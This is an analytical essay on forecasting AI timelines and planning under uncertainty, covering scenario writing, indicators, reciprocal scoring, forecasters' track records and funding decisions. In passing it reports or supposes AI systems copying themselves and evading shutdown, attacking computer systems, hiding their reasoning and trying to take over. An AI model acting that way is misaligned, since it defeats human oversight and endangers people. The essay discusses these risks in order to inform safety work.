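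AI Futures Project had already explained why it would present a policy this way. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a believable story in which they work. It quotes Gwern asking people who want America to beat China to AGI what America would do in the year before China caught up. Anyone writing a scenario about that year has to answer that question. Writing a scenario also exposed a gap in the project's own plan for America and China to agree to pause. Neither could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist, so the project added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

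The authors recommend asking at each point whether every government and company is doing what best serves its interests. This catches plans that depend on someone's unexplained goodwill. A commenter replied that leaders often act out of pride or on a whim, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives may be less realistic than it looks.

### When detail makes a story too convincing

Each detail added to a story makes it less likely, because all the details have to be true together. But it can also make the story easier to picture, and so easier to believe. "The government takes over an AI company by 2030" must be at least as likely as "the government takes over an AI company in March 2028 after a cyberattack on a hospital", but the longer version may sound more convincing because it includes a cause. Psychologists call the tendency to judge events by how easily they can be imagined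 the simulation heuristic.

AI Futures Project accepts the objection, saying that relying too much on one story may be the biggest risk of writing it. A story also hides its authors' doubts, since few would interrupt the narrative to give the next event a 38% chance. The project answers that abstract arguments leave even more confusion undiscovered, that outside reviewers can find the parts an author has glossed over, and that footnotes can record how confident the authors are. It also advises planners to choose policies that would work in many other futures, and plans to write more scenarios with different starting points.

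These are sensible precautions, but nobody has tested whether they are enough. *AI 2027* gave its later median dates in a footnote, and in November 2025 a notice had to be added to the introduction because readers kept reading 2027 as a confident prediction. Scenario sets such as the British one avoid giving a single story this kind of authority, but they give no indication of what is likely.

Readers can correct for the effect by counting a story's turning points. If there are ten, and each has a 60% chance of going as described, the whole story has a 0.6% chance. This is a good reason not to rely on the particular sequence of events, but it is not a reason to dismiss the danger at the end of it, because many different paths may lead to the same disaster. Every detailed account of the next ten years is very unlikely, including the ones in which nothing much happens.

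## Checking and revising a forecast before its date arrives

A planner who acts on a forecast for 2060 needs to judge it before then. People who disagree about the distant future often disagree about the next few years too, so a forecaster can check those nearer expectations as their dates arrive.

### Indicators that separate rival views

Suppose a forecaster gives fast AI progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance, which is odds of 1 to 3. She looks for an indicator, an early event that is much more likely under one scenario than the other. She might choose an AI system completing a three-month research project unaided by the end of 2028, and judge this four times as likely if progress is fast. If it happens, she multiplies the odds by four to get 4 to 3, which raises her probability of fast progress to 57%.

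If the event doesn't happen, how much she should revise her forecast depends on the two probabilities themselves, not just their ratio. If the event has an 80% chance on the fast view and 20% on the slow one, its absence cuts her odds on the fast view from 1 to 3 to 1 to 12, or about 8%. If the chances are 8% and 2%, its absence only lowers her from 25% to 24%, and absence is by far the likelier result. A good indicator is therefore an event that is very likely on at least one of the views.

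In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed about AI risk to look for such indicators together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven of the 22 participants were "concerned", mainly AI safety researchers, and eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters. They disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

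By the end of the project, each side could state the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed. The concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so these three would probably have lowered them without the project.

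Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible indicators and turned the most promising into questions that would resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would consider the risk if the event happened. The table gives some of the group medians.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics |
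|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least a 5% chance | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
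| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The METR question would narrow the disagreement most. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, and a negative one would slightly lower the concerned group's. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Several popular indicators did worse. The median participant on each side would not change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% a year or if the government required safety tests before deployment. Both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve many open problems in mathematics by 2030. It has since done so, but both groups had said beforehand that this would hardly affect their view of the danger.

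Part of the explanation is that a consistent forecaster's present estimate equals the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore cannot think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1% or higher. The year 2030 is also early to test a disagreement about the whole century. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their chances of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were fairly similar, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Their dispute is largely about timing, so indicators that resolve in the 2030s and 2040s may distinguish their views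 better.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is reasonable because respected colleagues have reasons for changing their minds, but the question doesn't identify what evidence would lead them to do so.

The numbers are rough. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions. When they spent about an hour on the METR question, the concerned group's median fell from 40% to 25%. Nobody asked them how they would react to several surprises at once, which might shift their views much more than any single event. The participants also came from the extremes of the debate, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned group. People with moderate views may find it easier to learn from the next few years.

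### Scoring people on one another's answers

Indicators take years to resolve, so they can't be used to reward forecasters now for taking care over a question about 2100. Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward accuracy immediately. An organiser puts the same question to two separate groups of skilled forecasters and asks each person to predict the other group's median answer. If someone predicts *r* and the median turns out to be *m*, the penalty might be (*r* − *m*)². Participants who can't communicate have to work out what careful people would conclude from the evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if they all expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

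Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions with known outcomes. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring or to a proper scoring rule that used the outcomes. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat a control group. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, forecasters under reciprocal scoring also spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources as those scored on outcomes. But the people whose answers they had to predict differed from them in skill, which gave them a stronger reason to be honest than usual. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but nobody could observe the true effects,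 so the study showed only that the teams agreed.

The method can suppress private information. An engineer might know of an unpublished result that raises her estimate from 5% to 20%. If she expects the other group to answer 5%, she scores best by answering 5% too, and the planner never learns of the result.

Participants may also profit from coordinating. The review describes an online experiment by Gao and colleagues with a related method, peer prediction, which pays people for reports that fit those of other respondents. Over many rounds, players learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better than the truth, while people paid a flat fee were more honest. Cheating was very easy in that game and honesty took no effort, so the experiment probably exaggerates the danger for a one-off forecast that takes hours of research.

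Even honest participants can share a mistake, and reciprocal scoring does not penalise it. In 2022, the superforecasters' median forecast gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-level Mathematical Olympiad result by July 2025. AI did reach that level, yet someone who had predicted the median exactly would have received a perfect reciprocal score. On a question about 2100, no result would expose such a mistake for decades.

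Participants in the 2022 tournament also predicted one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the fifth of superforecasters who did this best with the fifth who did it worst. The best put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 0.4%, and the worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper favours the interpretation that the better predictors understood their opponents' arguments and still thought the risk was low. Another possible explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Because most participants gave low estimates, someone with a low estimate could guess the others' answers fairly well without understanding their arguments.

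Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose supplementing ordinary scoring with reciprocal scoring for judgements that no event will settle, such as which questions are most informative and which policies would reduce a risk most. Using both is safer than using reciprocal scoring alone, because ordinary scores on near-term questions can reveal when the group that sets the standard is wrong.

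### Scoring forecasts for the next year or two

The website AI Digest ran a survey that asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
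| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents forecast benchmark scores well, though later respondents had some help on FrontierMath. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on that benchmark to about 24% and left less progress to predict. The respondents' largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where their starting point was outdated. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that American government testers had already measured a score of 45%, which the survey's organisers did not know.

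The revenue forecast also started from an outdated figure. The median forecast implied growth of about 3.4 times in a year. The same growth from the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official rating of three dangers. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three, so the medians have a Brier score of 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much, but the contrast with the benchmark results suggests that people who can predict test scores may not be able to predict dangers.

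The most useful comparison for long-range forecasting is between respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 and those who expected this later. The two groups were about equally accurate. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but people can also disagree about the date because they interpret the scores differently. One year of benchmark scores did not show which group's date was better.

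AI Digest drew a narrow sample, recruiting mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Three quarters of all respondents gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. The survey included no comparison group of senior researchers, sceptics or members of the public, so it can't show whether sharing this community's outlook made anyone more accurate.

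Todd's October 2026 review of eighteen months of forecasts covers more groups, including members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he had joined.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
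| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two questions were more optimistic than most of the panel's but still far too low. He had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

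He gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of benchmark curves. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects two more points each time will fall far behind. He says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes and his forecasts had improved.

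Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He also chose which forecasts to review, so a sceptic might have picked a less flattering set. Most of his examples concern revenue or tasks with checkable answers, and all come from one period of rapid progress. They provide almost no evidence about whether people will keep control of AI.

A forecaster who finds that she has underestimated the pace of progress still has to decide how far to move her long-range forecast. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, faced this problem on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). In January she had listed five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance. By mid-August AI had finished a *Pokémon* game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, both from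 the easier list. It had also arguably done the mathematics for a paper in a leading journal, which was on the harder list. But no AI was close to organising a wedding for a hundred guests. Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected.

She did not think this meant she should raise her probabilities for extreme outcomes by a similar proportion. In the January Planned Obsolescence post, she had given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. She had chosen her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. Her restraint is sensible, because faster progress in mathematics should shorten a forecast only to the extent that the forecast depended on mathematical ability. It should shorten the forecast much less if the remaining obstacle is the reliability and judgement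 needed for tasks such as planning a wedding.

### Keeping a record of revisions

The AI Futures Project publishes its revisions, with reasons, every few months. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, and that December the project's new model gave later dates. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years, with superintelligence in 2034. Much of that apparent delay came from comparing the year in the *AI 2027* story with a median forecast. Kokotajlo had said his dates were already later than 2027 when the story came out and had since moved only a bit later, to "around 2030". The following January, the project published a post to correct such misunderstandings.

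The later revisions all brought the dates forward.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The Superhuman AI Researcher is a more advanced milestone than the Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

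In April the AI Futures Project cited new models, METR's revised tasks and a shorter estimated doubling time for the METR time horizon. Kokotajlo had also thought that an Automated Coder must succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take three years of human work, but he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles steadily every four months, this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months, a third of the total change in his forecast.

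In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways of estimating the date in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one based on how much AI was speeding up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Their dates moved only slightly, and the better methods made them somewhat more confident. By then, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of how fast events were moving from 65% to about 75% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*.

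Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the dates sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. They calculate that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. In August, even the most aggressive settings, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

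Whether such a swing is a sensible response or a sign of instability depends partly on its size. If a forecaster always makes full use of the evidence, she can't predict the direction of her next revision, so her successive changes are uncorrelated. The final answer is 1 or 0. It follows that if she starts at probability *p*, the squares of all her changes should add up, on average, to

*p*(1 − *p*)

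In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, so the expected total of the squared changes in his forecast is 0.25. A jump to 90% would add only 0.16, so one large revision is compatible with good forecasting. Five swings back and forth between 50% and 90% would add up to 0.8, which would suggest that he was reacting to noise.

The test requires probabilities for one fixed event, and medians are a poor substitute. Suppose a forecaster gives 48% by the end of 2027 and 52% by the end of 2031. Adding three percentage points to both figures moves the median by about two years, although she has hardly changed her mind. Another problem is that the milestone changes halfway down the table.

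Three successive revisions in the same direction may mean the forecasters had been reacting too slowly, although three random revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people should have updated months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was moving. He also thinks some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The April update partly supports his first complaint, because it gave little weight to the views of company researchers who expected automated research soon.

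The November evidence justifies moving towards earlier dates, but how far to move is less clear. Suppose a forecaster had given a 20% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. If METR's finding is six times as likely if that happens as if it doesn't, she should move to 60%. If it is only twice as likely, she should move to 33%. METR would not have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the 80% share is a guess about a single company.

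Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn that finding into a date. One kept only the runs of their model in which AI had sped up progress by the observed amount, and gave a median of February 2027. Such runs were rare, so this date relies on unusual results from a model that had just failed a test, and they could not establish why it failed. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Several of these use figures from Anthropic or its employees' reports of how much AI helps them, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

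The record is more a sign of responsiveness than of instability, because each change followed new evidence that the forecasters named. It also suggests that their ranges were too narrow, because they became more confident in August, just before their largest revision. Anyone keeping a similar record should state the exact event, its conditions and the probability for the same few dates each time. The condition matters in this case because a government-ordered pause in 2027 would leave the forecast untested rather than wrong. A record should also separate changes caused by new evidence from changes caused by a new method or definition.

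A forecaster can also write down in advance what would make her reverse a revision. Someone who now gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 could state how fast AI progress should be by June if she is right, and how far she will lower her estimate if progress has fallen back to its old rate.

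## Choosing a strategy when the date is uncertain

If a forecaster raises her probability that AI will arrive early from 20% to 60%, whether she should change her plans depends on what each available project would achieve if AI arrived early and if it arrived late.

### Two projects and a threshold

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. The first would start next month and test today's AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The second would spend eight years developing a way to build AI that people can prove safe. The new method would come too late to help if transformative AI arrives within eight years, but if it arrives later, the method would be far more valuable than tests of obsolete systems.

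| | AI arrives within eight years | AI arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate project | 1 | 0.3 |
| Eight-year project | 0 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that AI arrives within eight years, the expected values are

immediate project = *p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.7*p*

eight-year project = 2(1 − *p*)

The immediate project and the eight-year project are equally valuable when *p*, the probability that the eight-year project finishes too late, is 1.7/2.7, or about 63%. The immediate project is better only above that. The eight-year project can therefore be the better choice even when it will probably finish too late. At 60%, for example, it is worth 0.80, and the immediate project is worth 0.72.

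The funder needs the probability of arrival by the project's finishing date, which a median doesn't give. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, breaks down Kokotajlo's then-current distribution by American presidential term. That distribution gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current term, and 35% during the next, which ends in January 2033. Together these already make 63% in about seven years, so on Kokotajlo's forecast the immediate project was slightly better. Ord's own distribution, for a somewhat different milestone, gives about 20% within five years and 50% by 2038. This implies roughly a third within eight years, which makes the eight-year project two and a half times as valuable as the immediate one.

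The payoffs matter as much as the probabilities. If the eight-year project were worth 1 instead of 2 in the late case, the threshold would drop to 41%. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* tries to estimate such payoffs for three dates at which AI might fully automate AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. Two contributors guessed how good the future would be for each date if people avoided an AI takeover. Both rated 2035 highest; one put it 29% above 2027 and the other 54% above. They thought an early date would make an extreme concentration of power more likely, and a late one would give authoritarian governments more influence.

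On those figures, a researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on the 2027 case only if she could cut the risk by 1.3 to 1.5 points there. If she also thinks 2035 is twice as likely, she needs 2.6 to 3.1 points. The note concludes that experienced people who can start at once should focus on early dates, and that funders should focus on dates nearer 2035 because large sums take time to put to use. One contributor calls some of the inputs "illegible guesses", so a reader with different views about China or the risk of coups could rank the two cases the other way.

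### When a better forecast is worth paying for

If the funder could learn for certain whether AI would arrive within eight years, she would always choose the right project. The table shows how much she would gain.

| Chance of arrival within eight years | Immediate project | Eight-year project | With perfect knowledge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.44 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
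| 63% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.37 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.17 |

Knowledge is most useful at the threshold, where the funder can't tell which project to choose, and least useful when one project is clearly better.

Real forecasting research only shifts probabilities. Suppose she starts at 50%, and a study is equally likely to move her to 40% or 60%. She would choose the eight-year project either way, so the study is worth nothing to her. If the study would instead move her to 20% or 80%, she would switch to the immediate project half the time and gain 0.46 units of value when she did, so the study is worth 0.23 units on average. If one unit is worth $10 million to her, she should pay up to $2.3 million for the study, provided that the result comes before she has to choose. Ord doubts that much of the uncertainty will be resolved before AI is transforming the world, which would limit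 what anyone can gain by waiting.

A funder who can split her money between projects needs a less precise forecast. Suppose each project has diminishing returns, so that quadrupling its budget only doubles its value. If she thinks early arrival is 50% likely, she should give the immediate project about 30% of the money, and at 60% she should give it about 45%. But if her probability rises from 50% to 60% and she keeps the old split, she loses only about 1% of the achievable value. Moderate revisions to an AI timeline, which attract a lot of attention, should hardly change a diversified budget.

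### Research programmes

The clearest documented case of a changed plan comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Its Safeguarded AI programme aims to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. In November 2025, shortly before applications were due to close, ARIA cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Programme director David Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations, and that METR's measurements showed the same. He now expected AI companies to develop most of the abilities he needed without the programme's money. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, reports that ARIA moved the competition's £18 million to tools for mathematically checking software and other systems.

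Fast progress can make a long project worthless by the time it finishes, even if transformative AI is still far away, because someone else's AI has already done the work. The two-project example leaves out this effect. Dalrymple also gave the more familiar reason that, with "shorter timelines to societal change", he wanted results sooner. He therefore turned to computer security, where a team can quickly see whether its methods work.

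A research group can move to shorter projects without changing its forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, used to work mainly towards a full explanation of how those networks function. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift towards research that can help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons are mostly present needs: models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, and some have attacked real computer systems. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

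Someone who expects transformative AI very soon can still reasonably do slow research. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, thinks AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, according to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Yet he mainly leads a centre developing a theoretical backup in case today's ways of controlling AI fail completely. Few other people could do that work, and it would be extremely valuable if there were time for it.

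### How fast to spend

A funder can also save money and spend it later. Suppose that waiting a year lets the money do *g* more good, because investments grow or better projects appear, and that there is a chance *h* that AI arrives during the year and makes the money useless. Waiting is better only if

(1 + *g*)(1 − *h*) > 1

If the yearly chance of arrival, *h*, is 10%, the yearly return on growth, *g*, must exceed 11% for spending on growth to beat direct work. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, at 10–25% a year. If spending on growth kept earning that return, it would beat direct work as long as *h* stayed below about 9–20%. Ord's 20% over five years is about 4% a year, which is below that range. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast, at least 35% before 2028,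 would justify spending almost everything now.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed as much as in all of 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) attributes the increase to shorter timelines and to an expected wave of new donations, which organisations can use well only if they have had time to hire and plan. The second reason would favour early spending even if transformative AI were decades away. The head of the programme is uncertain about dates and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if timelines are long. Coefficient Giving has some teams that hedge across dates and one that plans only for transformative AI within a few years.

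AI safety work is limited by a shortage of grantmakers as well as by money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, says that as timelines shortened, Coefficient Giving's staff put more effort into designing new organisations and finding founders for them. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, so they closed an open call for proposals. Other funders are growing too. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Longview Philanthropy as giving $60 million in 2025 and planning to give $350 million in 2026.

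### Training people

A doctorate or a new research field takes years to produce results. On Ord's forecast, a project that takes five years to produce results loses only about 20% of its value to the chance that transformative AI arrives first. He had thought it was too late to write another book, but this calculation changed his mind. On Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which has a median of 2030, the same project loses more than half its value.

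In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord argues that losing half of a project's value may be acceptable if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. He gives two examples of how such work compounds. A charity he co-founded in 2009 to encourage giving now has more than 10,000 members, and AI governance grew in ten years from an idea he did not at first understand into a field with hundreds of practitioners. But he chose these cases knowing that they had succeeded, and most new organisations and fields do not grow like that. He also accepts that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which is a reason to contribute early. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should keep to it about half the time.

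Training can also take less time than a doctorate. Replying to a reader of the recruitment post, a Coefficient Giving manager named four people hired during or soon after university who directed large sums and shaped strategy within 18 months. The organisation can hire only a limited number of such people before it needs more experienced managers, who take longer to train.

### Timing regulation

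The same policy can help if AI arrives early and do harm if it arrives late. American controls on exports of advanced chips slow Chinese developers for the next few years, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Ord points out that by 2035 China would have had 13 years to do so. He reports that officials considered this danger when they drafted the controls but had earlier arrival dates in mind.

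Rules on AI development also take years to write and enforce, so governments must begin before they know the date. Christiano argues for slowing down now, so that the security and oversight needed to stop later are in place when stopping matters most. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown. The heads of OpenAI and Nvidia replied that companies could set a safe pace themselves, and President Trump rejected new rules and called the fears "a hoax". Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic later postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei attributed the delay to stricter safety standards and again asked for laws on testing and the pace of development.

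Legislators can reduce their dependence on a date by tying rules to what AI can do. Ord suggests that a moratorium might set a ceiling on capability, a limit on yearly gains, or a cap on the computation that companies use to automate AI research. Such a rule would take effect at the right moment, whether in 2028 or 2048, if governments had passed it in time and could measure capability well enough. It would also have to last, and to work almost perfectly. Convergence Analysis calculates that a 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to almost a two-in-three chance over a century, so a moratorium with small gaps gives people more time but does not remove the danger.

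### The case against relying on distant forecasts

Open Philanthropy found the record of long-range forecasts too sparse to learn much from, and even Cotra's careful model was badly wrong about algorithms. A deeper objection is that people cannot predict the effects of their own actions in the distant future. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that no rational person would base a choice on forecasts beyond a few centuries.

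Christian Tarsney turned this worry into a model in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. Longtermists hold that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Vitamin A supplements would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. Work against extinction would raise the chance of human survival by a tiny amount *p*, but each year afterwards there is a chance *r* that some unrelated event cancels the difference, for example a later catastrophe that would have killed everyone anyway. If survival is worth *v* healthy years annually, and *v* stays constant, the expected benefit is about

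*p* × *v* / *r*

The larger *r* is, the faster the predictable effect fades. Tarsney chose a very cautious *p* of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If ten billion healthy people live on Earth and never leave, work against extinction is then the better choice only if cancelling events happen less than once in 50 million years. If people go on to settle space at a tenth of the speed of light, *v* keeps growing, and the break-even rate is about once in 7,400 years. The most pessimistic published estimate of near-term risk that Tarsney cites is a 50% chance that humanity does not survive the century, which implies a yearly rate about fifty times that break-even rate. He concludes that the longtermist case is robust for someone who simply maximises expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, it depends on minuscule chances of astronomical benefits, which many people refuse to base decisions on.

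This is a serious problem for plans justified by the next million years, but less so for plans about AI, because the people at risk include everyone now alive. Tarsney also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. At that rate, $1 million saves about 800 of the eight billion people living today, which beats the supplements even without counting future generations. With Tarsney's own *p*, it saves almost nobody. The two values of *p* differ by a factor of five million, so whether to fund work on preventing extinction depends far more on how far money can reduce the risk than on how predictable the distant future is.

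Effects can also fade over a few years. Ord expects that by 2035 different companies may lead, new methods may have replaced today's, and the politics of AI may be unrecognisable. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that such changes make the eight-year project irrelevant. Its payoff then falls from 2 to 0.86, and the immediate project is the better choice if the chance of early arrival exceeds 36%, rather than 63%. Sceptics of long-range prediction therefore have a good argument against long projects designed around present conditions, even if the forecast date is right.

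Even so, every option, including doing nothing, relies on a forecast. Anyone who has to choose between the two projects and picks the eight-year one is acting as if the chance of early arrival were below 63%, even if she has never stated a number. Doing neither makes sense only if both are worth less than other uses of the money, and that judgement also depends on a forecast. Distrust of forecasts doesn't justify assuming a late date either. If a planner is sure that AI will arrive between 2040 and 2050, and then learns that such forecasts are often wrong by decades, she should give some probability to the early 2030s as well as to the 2070s. Ord compares officials who pick whichever credible date suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

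### Plans that work in many futures

In robust planning, the planner looks for a project that does acceptably in every future she takes seriously, so she can choose without settling on a probability. One rule is to pick the project with the best worst-case result. Another is to pick the one with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much less a project achieves than the best project would have achieved in the same future. The table also includes a flexible project, such as building security tools that protect both present and later systems.

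| | AI within eight years | AI later | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate project | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Eight-year project | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Flexible project | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Without the flexible project, the two rules lead to opposite choices, because the immediate project has the better worst result but the eight-year project has the smaller regret. Neither rule depends on how likely each future is, so the choices would be the same whether the chance of early arrival was 5% or 95%. Ord objects to minimising regret because, although people dread spending years on something that AI makes pointless, feeling foolish afterwards doesn't show that the choice was wrong.

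When the flexible project is available, it is the best choice under both rules. It also has the highest expected value if the chance of early arrival is between 50% and 82%. Having this option makes a forecast less useful to the funder. At a 63% chance of early arrival, perfect knowledge is worth 0.42 to her instead of 0.63. But if the chance is only 10%, choosing the flexible project means giving up more than a third of what the eight-year project would achieve. Robust planning works best when it is used to find good options and rough probabilities are used to choose between them.

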